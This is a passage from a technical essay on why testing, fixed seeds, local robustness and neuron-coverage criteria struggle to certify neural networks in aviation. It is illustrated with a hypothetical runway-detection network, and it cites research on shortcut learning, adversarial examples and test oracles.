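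At least three rules fit the original images, which could be classified by shape, by location or, since the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. Nothing in the data favours shape, and the developers never specified that the procedure should use it. The family of functions does matter, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location in this way.

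Real data sets contain less obvious versions of the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learnt to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove such cues, because the token appears in the additional scans too.

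It is hard to say who made a mistake in the pneumonia case. The scans were genuine, and the training procedure lowered the loss as intended. The developers could have looked for the token, but they would have needed a reason to suspect it. One possible check is to train a second model to predict the source of each image. If it succeeds, the images carry a marker that the main model could also be using.

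### Initialisation and optimisation

Before training starts, the script fills the weights with random numbers, and it then usually presents the examples in random order. The initial weights and the order both come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two training runs with the same script, data and settings but different seeds will produce different networks.

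Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained each of several networks 16 times under identical conditions and measured how much the resulting models differed. For one small network, accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 99.0 per cent across the 16 models. Four of those runs had failed, which any developer would notice. With such failures excluded, the best and worst runs of another small network still differed in accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

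Researchers fixed all the random seeds and trained an image classifier 16 times on the same graphics processor, but its accuracy still varied between 77.3 and 80.2 per cent. This happened because a graphics processor carries out many additions at once and doesn't always combine them in the same order. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 0.004s first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

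Models with similar overall accuracy can differ much more on individual classes. In those fixed-seed runs, the share of camels that the classifier recognised ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent. This was the widest gap for any class with fixed seeds, but with default settings the gap within a class reached 100 percentage points. The two camel percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the test may have included few camels. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still have thought the 16 models nearly interchangeable. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 84 per cent of 901 researchers and practitioners were unaware or unsure that runs with fixed seeds could vary.

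Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), found that the random behaviour of low-level software libraries can matter as much as a new set of initial weights. Even changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent led to substantially different performance. Training amplifies tiny differences, so their source matters little. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that 50 runs with the same seed showed 74 to 87 per cent of the spread of runs with different seeds. A deterministic processor would not necessarily remove most of this spread, because the sources of variation do not simply add up.

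In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, a total of 18,600 training runs. They configured the software to avoid random behaviour in the hardware, and checked on several machines that one pass through the training data gave the same result each time for the same seed. Training can therefore be repeatable under tight control, although the earlier experiments might suggest otherwise.

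With the hardware controlled, changing only the random seed still changed the scores. In 26 of the 28 image classification experiments, the scores followed a bell curve or came close to one, although earlier studies had suggested that such scores usually do not. Forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. For image classifiers, the average score did not predict how much the scores would vary between runs. Most studies use three to ten seeds, which Coakley and Gundersen consider too few to reveal rare bad runs.

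### Selecting the final model

A developer who has trained 100 versions of a model will want to keep the best one. If all 100 have a true accuracy of 99 per cent, and their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 99.25 per cent on a set of 10,000 images. The developer may then report an improvement that does not exist. The fault lies in using the same images to choose the model and to judge it, and not in the script that picks the highest score, which contains no bug. Testing the chosen version on new images held by another team would expose the fault.

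A test score may not distinguish between versions of a model that behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper describes such processes as common in deep learning and as a key reason why models do unexpectedly badly in real use. Developers often treat the resulting models as equivalent because their scores match.

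Suppose a team trains 50 copies of the runway finder with different random seeds, and each copy is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images. The copies have equal scores, but any two may fail on the same 100 images or on entirely different ones. Equal scores also don't limit how much the copies can differ on images unlike any in the test, such as those from a new type of camera. All 50 copies come from the same script and data, so a reviewer who approves the training process for one has approved it for all.

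Neither half of premise 3 covers underspecification. No developer has made an identifiable error, and every copy has the same residual error on the test set.

### Two runway detectors

The runway finder shows how these problems combine. The figures in this example are invented. A team collects 100,000 images at 20 airports, divides them at random into training, validation and test sets, and trains two networks. Each network is right on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images. One relies on the runway's painted markings. The other relies on the surrounding terrain, such as a bend in a river or a row of hangars, because at each airport these landmarks always lie in the same direction from the runway.

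| Test | Relies on markings | Relies on terrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 images from the 20 airports | 9,900 right | 9,900 right |
| 1,000 images from a new airport | 985 right | 40 right |
| 1,000 images from the 20 airports with the runway digitally removed | 990 right | 30 right |
| 1,000 images from the 20 airports with snow over the markings | 310 right | 970 right |

The original test gives the team no reason to prefer either network. A score of 99 per cent is also misleading about the kind of failure to expect. A three-minute approach produces 1,800 images, so the team would expect about 18 wrong outputs, which a simple filter could smooth out if they were scattered. At the new airport, the network that relies on terrain would be wrong on about 1,730 images, and its errors could be consistent and look plausible to the crew.

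Each of the other tests breaks one of the links that held throughout the original data. The snow test shows that the markings are also a shortcut, though a milder one, because snow can hide the markings on a real runway. A team that ran only the snow test would choose the network that relies on terrain.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of a model for prostate cancer, calls such checks stress tests. Testers can examine subgroups of the data, use data from a different source, or alter an input in one specific way and see whether the output changes as it should. The study checks whether the predicted risk moves steadily in one direction as a single factor changes. Testers could run a similar check on the runway finder by shifting the runway a few pixels to the left and requiring the output to move with it.

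Engineers can also use software that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If it highlights the river, they have a good reason to reject the network. But *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) summarises work by Brunet and colleagues, which found that models with equally strong test performance can yield different explanations. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the analysis after every retraining, because a reassuring result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

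### What fixed seeds, data controls and repeated training leave

Manufacturers have a reasonable reply to much of this. They can fix the seeds, use deterministic software and archive the data so that an investigator can reproduce the training run. They can also argue that only one frozen model goes into the aircraft, and that if engineers test it thoroughly, the models the other 99 seeds would have produced don't matter to passengers.

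An authority approves a particular product, so the evidence should come from that product. Fixing the random seed selects one of the functions that training could have produced and makes it reproducible, but does not make it a good one. Nor does the seed keep the result stable when something else changes. If the team corrects a few hundred labels and retrains with the same seed, it gets a new network, which may perform differently in snow even though the corrections had nothing to do with snow.

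Data controls do more for safety because they address the faults that are easiest to correct. Redman and colleagues call for managing the data properly and checking it at each stage of development, instead of running one large test at the end. Labelling a sample independently would reveal the half-second lag, and splitting the data by airport would reveal the reliance on terrain. These measures apply the reasoning of premise 3 about code to data, and they should work about as well as software review for the faults that people know to look for.

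Repeated training shows how much the outcome depends on chance. If 20 versions of the runway finder disagree about an image, the data have not determined the answer, and engineers know where to collect more. However, more runs do not make the training process more stable. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) reports the results of training an image classifier on a small data set 8 times and then another 80 times. Average accuracy was 57 per cent in the first batch and 58 per cent in the second, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in both.

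Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 20 versions learn from the same labels, so all 20 will reproduce a lag that affects every label. If every runway in the collection has a service road along its left side, all 20 may rely on the road, and splitting the data by airport won't reveal this because the test airports have the road too. Faults of this kind and the residual error remain after the team has applied every control it knows.

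To find the reliance on the road, someone has to think of it first and then obtain images of runways without one.

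## Why a few tests cannot stand for all inputs

According to premise 4, a few chosen tests can stand for all the inputs that nobody tests. The runway finder takes 65,536 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so the number of different images it could receive is

256^65,536 ≈ 10^157,826

A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

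The size of this number alone does not rule out certifying a machine-learning function, because testers cannot try every input of most conventional programs either. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Authorities regularly approve software with too many inputs to test, including the software in every airliner now flying.

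### How requirements and code divide the inputs

A few tests of the landing-gear horn can stand for all heights because the requirement and the code divide the heights into the same classes. A reviewer can find the code's division in the line that makes the comparison. Within each class, the correct output is the same for every height, and the program computes it in the same way.

Mistakes are most likely where two classes of inputs meet. If a programmer writes "at or below 500" instead of "below 500", the horn is wrong only at 500 feet. Testers therefore choose 499, 500 and 501 feet and need few other heights.

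The assumption that a program treats all inputs in a class alike can still be wrong. If the program stores the height in a 16-bit signed number, which can't exceed 32,767, then 40,000 feet may wrap round to minus 25,536, and the horn will sound at cruising height. Testers know about this kind of mistake and look for it. Delseny and colleagues describe robustness tests under DO-178C that use invalid values, failed inputs and overflowing timers as well as equivalence classes. An equivalence class is therefore a hypothesis about the program that people can check against the code.

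### Why pixels have no usable classes

People write the rules of conventional software deductively, whereas a learning procedure induces them from data (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*). So the runway finder has no line of code that compares a value with a threshold for "runway". The network applies the same multiplications and additions to almost every image. If taking the same path made inputs equivalent, almost all images would belong to one class, whether they showed a runway or not.

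The requirement does not help define equivalence classes either, because nobody can specify in terms of pixel values which images show a runway. Delseny and colleagues call these classes "extremely difficult to define" for such inputs.

A team could divide the flight conditions instead of the pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes landing images by six numbers, three for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its roll, pitch and yaw. Dividing each number's range into ten steps gives a million cells, and a team with a simulator could test one image from each. But each cell contains a vast number of images, because the six numbers leave out the light, the weather, the paint on the runway and the fields around it.

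Adding those conditions would make the cells smaller, but the network would still divide the images in its own way. A function's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output changes. For the horn, with the gear up, this is a single height. For the runway finder, it is a surface in a space with 65,536 dimensions, and testers can't place tests on either side of it because nobody knows where it lies. It may also cut through a cell, in which case one image from that cell can pass its test while others fail.

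### Local robustness and adversarial examples

A weaker assumption might still save the premise, namely that images which look almost identical get the same output. Engineers call this property local robustness. A function f is locally robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if

f(x + r) = f(x) for every change r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖ measures the size of the change, often as the largest change in any pixel. With ε = 8 grey levels, every pixel may then become up to 8 levels lighter or darker. For a network that reports coordinates, engineers would instead require the output to move by no more than a stated tolerance. If a network were locally robust around a test image, the test result would hold for all images within ε of it.

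Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping all pixels in the permitted range. The search resembles training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. It succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the result, an adversarial example, as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, intended to make the model give the wrong output.

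A faster method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With J as the loss, θ as the parameters and y as the correct label, the change is

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The method computes whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's classification of a photograph with a shift about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

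Such tiny shifts work because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a unit in the runway finder multiplies each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight with an average magnitude of 0.01, and adds up the results. Shifting each of the 65,536 pixels by one grey level (1/255), up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, changes the sum by 65,536 × 0.01 / 255, or about 2.6. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the sum typically changes by only about 0.01, which is smaller by a factor of about √65,536, or 256. A person would see no difference between the two altered images.

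Testers who add random noise to their images are therefore unlikely to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with crafted changes on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Crafted changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, made the network misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The crafted images also caused errors in other networks, at rates between 2 and 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks. Designers who use several networks to catch each other's mistakes therefore can't assume that the networks will fail on different inputs.

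A network's confidence score is little help in detecting these errors. One of the digit networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested was wrong on 89.4 per cent of images altered by the fast method, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. When they included altered images in the training, which is called adversarial training, the error rate on such images fell to 17.9 per cent. Adversarial training is still the most common defence.

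Defences against attacks have often looked stronger in tests than they were. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that new attacks had broken each published defence within a few weeks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that two researchers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks and found that the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points in most cases. A search that finds no adversarial example may simply have been too weak. Defences continue to improve, but the one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which raised one network's accuracy under attack by about 5 points, also modestly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

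Some sensitivity to small changes may be unavoidable. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved that for every possible classifier of n-by-n images, a small change is enough to move almost any image in all classes but one into a different class. The number of pixels that have to change grows only in proportion to n, although the image has n² pixels. However, "almost any image" covers all possible arrays of pixels, most of which are meaningless noise, so the theorem does not show how easily a realistic picture of a runway can change class.

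Even perfect local robustness around each test image would not restore premise 4. With ε = 8 grey levels, covering the runway finder's input space would take more than 10^77,000 test images. A team needs to cover only realistic images, but it cannot list those either. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan object to using local robustness as evidence because researchers choose the neighbourhoods arbitrarily and nobody can list all the points around which the output should stay constant. They therefore find it unclear which safety claim such an analysis could support.

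### Small changes without an attacker

The runway finder gets its images from a camera, and sensor noise will not push 65,536 pixels in exactly the wrong directions. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, concede that crafted changes are unlikely to occur naturally and usually cause no problems without an attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) offers one explanation, that the changes push an image off the "manifold of natural inputs", roughly the set of images a camera could record in the real world. If so, a network could be reliable on images in that set even if it is fragile outside it.

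Video can be used to test this, because neighbouring frames differ slightly and nobody has tampered with them. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows a network changing its classification between frames a fifteenth of a second apart that look the same to people. Shankar and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after. Four expert annotators discarded any frame that looked noticeably different or had a wrong label. The team then ran 45 classifiers on the remaining frames and compared their accuracy on the chosen frames with their accuracy on the worst frame in each set.

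The median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. Three models that also had to locate the objects lost 12 to 16 points. Their scores for location alone, which is the runway finder's task, fell by 11 to 12 points.

The score counts only the worst of about 20 frames, so these figures are not failure rates. A network that failed independently on only 1 per cent of frames would fail at least once in about 19 per cent of sets of 21 frames, which could produce a drop of this size. The drop still matters for premise 4, because each set that contributes to it contains an image that passes and a near-identical one that fails.

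Training on noisy images did not reduce the drop much, and Gu and colleagues found no training technique that helped all twelve network designs they tried. They found that more accurate networks were more robust.

Networks have improved a great deal since 2019. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six kinds of image alteration, including random noise, geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of the alterations relied on knowledge of the models' internals. On average, the alterations caused the best model to misclassify 10.3 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly. This error rate was about 3 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models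 ten times as large. The figure for data is hard to interpret because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Six people who classified masked images, choosing from ten possible answers, were right more than 93 per cent of the time even under the heaviest masks.

An aircraft camera will not see geometric masks or paintings of runways, so none of these percentages applies to the runway finder. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson advise testers to choose variations that are meaningful in operation. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to weather more meaningful than robustness to image contrast. The runway finder would need test images with low sun, fog and rain on the lens, each labelled with the correct answer.

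### Where the correct answers come from

A test needs an expected result to compare with the output, and the source of that result is called the test oracle. For the horn, the oracle is the requirement, from which anyone can work out that the horn should sound at 499 feet with the gear up. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. The problem is mild for a single runway image, because a person can mark the corners. But labelling by hand is too slow for large-scale testing, and the team would need new labels for every new set of images.

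Testers can reuse an image's label after altering the image slightly, as long as the change does not affect the right answer. Adding light fog to an image of a runway does not change the runway's position, so the label still holds. Thick enough fog hides the runway and makes the correct output "none", so someone has to decide how much fog is enough to change the label.

Simulation avoids the labelling, since the program that draws a runway already has the coordinates of its corners. Delseny and colleagues point out that the team must then justify the realism of the simulated images. They also think an automatic oracle for real images would be hard to build without machine learning.

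Some researchers use machine learning for this purpose. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) reviewed 22 studies, most of which trained a model to predict the expected output. For the runway finder, a large, slow network on the ground could label images for the small one in the aircraft. But an oracle that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of a million images will raise about 1,000 false alarms even if the runway finder is perfect, and people will have to examine each one. It will also miss errors that both networks share. If both were trained on labels with the half-second lag, both would give the same wrong position. The team would therefore need separate evidence that the oracle is reliable, just as it does for the runway finder.

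Metamorphic testing does not need expected outputs. Testers check only how the output changes when they alter the input in a known way, as in the stress test that shifts the runway a few pixels. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) describes it as a prominent technique for programs without an oracle. Metamorphic testing can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that an output is right. A network that always reports the runway 20 pixels too far to the right would still pass the shift test.

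### Functions with few inputs

All of this applies less strongly to a learnt function that takes only a few numbers as input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. Engineers had already computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in large tables. Neural networks compress these tables to fit in an aircraft computer's memory.

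The turning system consists of 40 networks. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading, on a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. The climbing system has nine networks, each with four inputs and a grid of 4,053,465 points. Christensen and colleagues ran every network on every point of its grid and compared the output with the original table, which gave the expected answer for each point. The networks matched the table on 99.65 per cent of the points for turning and 97.77 per cent for climbing. The team stored the table's advice for the remaining points in a smaller table, which the system checks before it uses a network. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point.

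In flight, the system rounds each measured situation to the nearest grid point. All situations that round to the same point get the same advice, as members of an equivalence class should. But that advice may not be right for all of them, because this system does not interpolate between grid points as the original systems did. For small networks of this kind, proofs can cover whole regions instead of single points.

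Both systems are reduced versions. The turning system, for example, assumes that each aircraft flies at a constant 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of situations would give about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the turning system. Checking one part would take about seven hours at the 20 microseconds per point they measured on an ordinary processor.

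The method stops being practical after a few more inputs. With 41 values for each input, a function of six inputs has about 4.8 billion grid points, which would take a little over a day to check at the same speed. Ten inputs would take about 8,500 years. The small runway-alignment network that Paul and colleagues studied has 128 inputs. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible images. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has the same number of possible inputs, but testers can work out every correct answer by arithmetic and read in the code how the routine computes the sum.

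## Why code coverage says little about a neural network

According to premise 5, code coverage shows what the tests missed, as it did with the branch that silenced the landing-gear horn. Higher development assurance levels require stricter coverage. Under DO-178C, level C software needs statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

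### Three measures applied to the horn

Suppose the horn must also sound below 500 feet when the gear sensor has failed. The program then contains this statement:

```
if height < 500 and (gear not locked or sensor failed):
    sound the horn
```

The whole expression after "if" is a decision, and it consists of three conditions that can each be true or false. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, so one test in which the horn sounds is enough. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. For MC/DC, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests do this:

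| Test | Below 500 feet | Gear not locked | Sensor failed | Horn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the sensor. A decision with ten conditions typically needs 11 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 1,024.

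If the programmer had written "sensor not failed" by mistake, tests 1 and 2 would miss the error even though they provide full decision coverage. Test 3 would catch it because the horn would sound. Similarly, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), early studies of conventional programs consistently found that tests which satisfied coverage criteria better also detected more faults, though the programs were small.

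Full coverage does not prove that the code is correct. If the tests use heights of 300 and 600 feet, they reach full MC/DC even if the programmer typed 400 instead of 500. Coverage also can't detect missing code, such as a forgotten sensor check. Teams measure coverage to find gaps, each of which reveals a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Traceability lets the team find out which.

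### One input runs all the code

Consider a network of two neurons, the simple units described earlier, that measures the contrast between two patches of an image. The patches have brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the network adds the outputs of its two neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

neuron 2 = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The code that computes both neurons could look like this:

```
for each neuron:
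    total = bias
    for each input:
        total = total + weight × input
    output = max(0, total)
```

Any input runs every line. The only decisions are whether to repeat each loop, and each of these is both true and false at some point in every run. Each decision has only one condition, so a single input gives full statement coverage, full decision coverage and full MC/DC. This holds whatever the weights are, because the code reads them as data. Some programmers would replace the last line with a comparison that sets negative totals to zero. Full coverage then requires one negative total and one non-negative total, and the input (0.9, 0.2) produces both, 0.7 and −0.7.

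Now suppose training had given neuron 2 the weights −1 and −1, so that it always outputs zero. The input (0.9, 0.2) still gives the correct contrast of 0.7 and covers all the code. But the input (0.2, 0.9) gives 0 instead of 0.7.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that recognise digits and photographs, steer cars or detect malicious software. One randomly chosen input ran every line of the Python code for most of the networks, and ten inputs did so for all of them. The runway finder's team would probably reach the coverage required at level B with the first few images, whether or not they had trained the network.

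Tests of this code are still useful because they help show that the aircraft computes the function that training produced. Suppose the runway finder stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127. A single product can reach 32,385, so a signed 16-bit total, which can't exceed 32,767, could overflow at the second pixel. The total over all 65,536 pixels can reach about 2.12 billion, which just fits into a signed 32-bit number. Testers can also run the same images through the aircraft's computer and the training software and compare the outputs. Delseny and colleagues mention the effects of floating-point arithmetic and the predictability of response times as further concerns in implementing a model.

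Coverage is still useful for its original purpose here, since a debugging branch left in the code would show up as lines that no test has run. But a network that finds runways by the surrounding terrain could pass all of these tests.

### Measuring coverage of neurons

Because the behaviour depends on the weights, researchers have tried to measure how much of the network the tests exercise, instead of how much of the code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

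neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test x) / (number of all neurons)

With t = 0, the input (0.9, 0.2) activates only neuron 1 of the contrast network, so coverage is 50 per cent. Adding the input (0.2, 0.9) raises it to 100 per cent. If neuron 2 always outputs zero, coverage stays at 50 per cent, which reveals a fault that code coverage missed.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed a set of finer criteria called DeepGauge. For most of them, testers record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, then check which parts of that range, or which values outside it, the tests reach (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Antidote or Placebo?*). The table applies the criteria to the two tests of the contrast network, assuming that both neurons' outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training.

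| Criterion | What it counts | Two tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons with an output above the threshold | 2 of 2 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Sections reached, with each neuron's training range cut into k equal sections | 4 of 8 |
| Boundary coverage | Regions reached below and above each neuron's training range | 0 of 4 |
| Strong activation coverage | Regions reached above each neuron's training range | 0 of 2 |
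| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Neurons with one of the k highest outputs in their layer | 2 of 2 |

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts MC/DC to neural networks with four criteria. One of them, sign-sign coverage, applies to pairs made up of a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next. The tests cover a pair if they include two inputs between which both neurons switch between positive and not positive, while no other neuron in the first neuron's layer switches. The first neuron corresponds to a condition in MC/DC, and the second to the decision.

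Suppose the contrast network has another unit in the next layer, which adds the two outputs and subtracts 0.5, so it is positive only when the contrast is strong. Between the inputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), neuron 1 and the new unit switch while neuron 2 stays at zero. Between (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), neuron 2 and the new unit switch. These three tests therefore give full sign-sign coverage. The amount of computation grows quickly for larger networks, because testers have to compare tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs. Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments partly for this reason.

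A network can satisfy these criteria and still be wrong. If training had given neuron 2 the weights −1.9 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, all three tests would still produce the correct outputs and achieve full neuron and sign-sign coverage. But the input (0.4, 1.0) would give a contrast of 0.44 instead of 0.6, and the unit in the next layer would miss it. Multisection coverage would help, because only inputs with a brighter second patch could fill neuron 2's empty sections, and nearly all of those would expose the error. Testers would still need to know the correct output for each new input.

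Neuron coverage is also coarse because it counts each neuron separately. A thousand neurons can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations, yet a single test could in principle switch them all on and reach 100 per cent coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports further corner-case behaviour found after coverage had reached 100 per cent.

### Experiments on coverage and faults

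Early evidence seemed to support measuring test coverage by the neurons activated. Pei and colleagues built a tool that takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until one network's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test had activated. Because the tool compares the networks with each other, nobody has to label the new inputs. The tool found thousands of inputs that produced such differences. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left for a photograph but steered right, into a guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly.

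The tool searches for disagreements directly, so its success does not show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues ran it with and without the coverage goal, three times each, starting from 2,000 images of digits. With the coverage goal, neuron coverage was little more than one percentage point higher, and the tool found fewer disagreements in every run, for example 776 instead of 871. The altered images differed 7 to 30 per cent more from the originals. Pei and colleagues consider this variety more valuable than the number of disagreements, because many disagreements can have the same underlying cause.

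Li and colleagues raised the same doubt about the field as a whole in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that alters images to cover more of this space will therefore find adversarial examples, and its success may be due more to the search for them than to the coverage it reaches.

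In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link more directly by deliberately changing coverage. They took two existing methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity, which let them generate test suites with higher neuron coverage. They found that, in most configurations, raising coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural-looking inputs and outputs spread less evenly over the classes. This may be because the search had to serve two goals, and the inputs that activate unused neurons are often not the ones that cause errors.

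*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-guided tool. Coverage went up, but the measures of the networks' quality did not go up with it.

Ren and colleagues examined seven coverage criteria on language models in 2026. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. Similar small changes to the text left the model's answers unchanged in one copy and made every answer wrong in the other. If coverage responds to errors, adding the copy with wrong answers should raise it much more than adding the other copy.

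Adding the wrong answers raised coverage, in one case from 45 to 67.5 per cent, but the harmless changes raised it almost as much. For models that generate text word by word, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and by 21.6 points without them. Averaged over all 33 comparisons, the difference was about 0.3 points. Several differences were statistically significant, so coverage may respond slightly to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to identify which set contains them. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide test generation, they obtained only 3 to 5 per cent more adversarial examples.

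These were language models, so the figures may not apply to the runway finder, which processes images. But *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) also cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between such criteria and a network's performance or its robustness to adversarial attacks.

High coverage can even give false reassurance. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that a test set may reach high neuron coverage because it has the same biases as the training set. If the runway finder has learnt to rely on hangars and river bends, test images from the same 20 airports will activate the neurons that respond to those landmarks, and coverage will be high. Images from a new airport might reveal the fault even though they activate fewer neurons.

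### The case for coverage, and what it would have to show

Supporters of these criteria reasonably reply that coverage in conventional software also measures how thorough the tests are, and that a single test that reveals a fault may cover very little code. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, therefore object to judging a criterion by whether adversarial examples score higher than ordinary images. They also note that researchers have rarely studied unaltered inputs that a network gets wrong. The negative experiments are thus weaker evidence about coverage for inputs such as an image of a runway in snow than for images with crafted pixel changes.

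Some evidence does favour coverage. Sun and colleagues found undesired behaviour in networks for digits and photographs using inputs generated under their coverage criteria. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit activated 74 neurons in common on average, out of about 84 active in each, while images of different digits shared only 46. Ren and colleagues found that coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with a more even balance of classes in 30. A team could reasonably use coverage to notice that its test images are all much alike, but premise 5 requires a stronger claim.

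More elaborate criteria also have problems. Kim and colleagues examined NLC, a 2023 criterion that measures how much neurons' outputs vary, alone and together. For one neuron, two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls although the team has tested more. NLC's designers fixed this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

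Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage score should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should give testers a stopping point. Simple neuron coverage meets these conditions, so they are not sufficient. Researchers would also have to show that test sets with higher coverage find more faults of many kinds, preferably faults that developers have actually made. Kim and colleagues know of no comprehensive collection of such faults and suggest planting artificial ones in the meantime. In a small trial with 101 deliberately damaged networks, ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered images, which the original network still classified as before, exposed 46.

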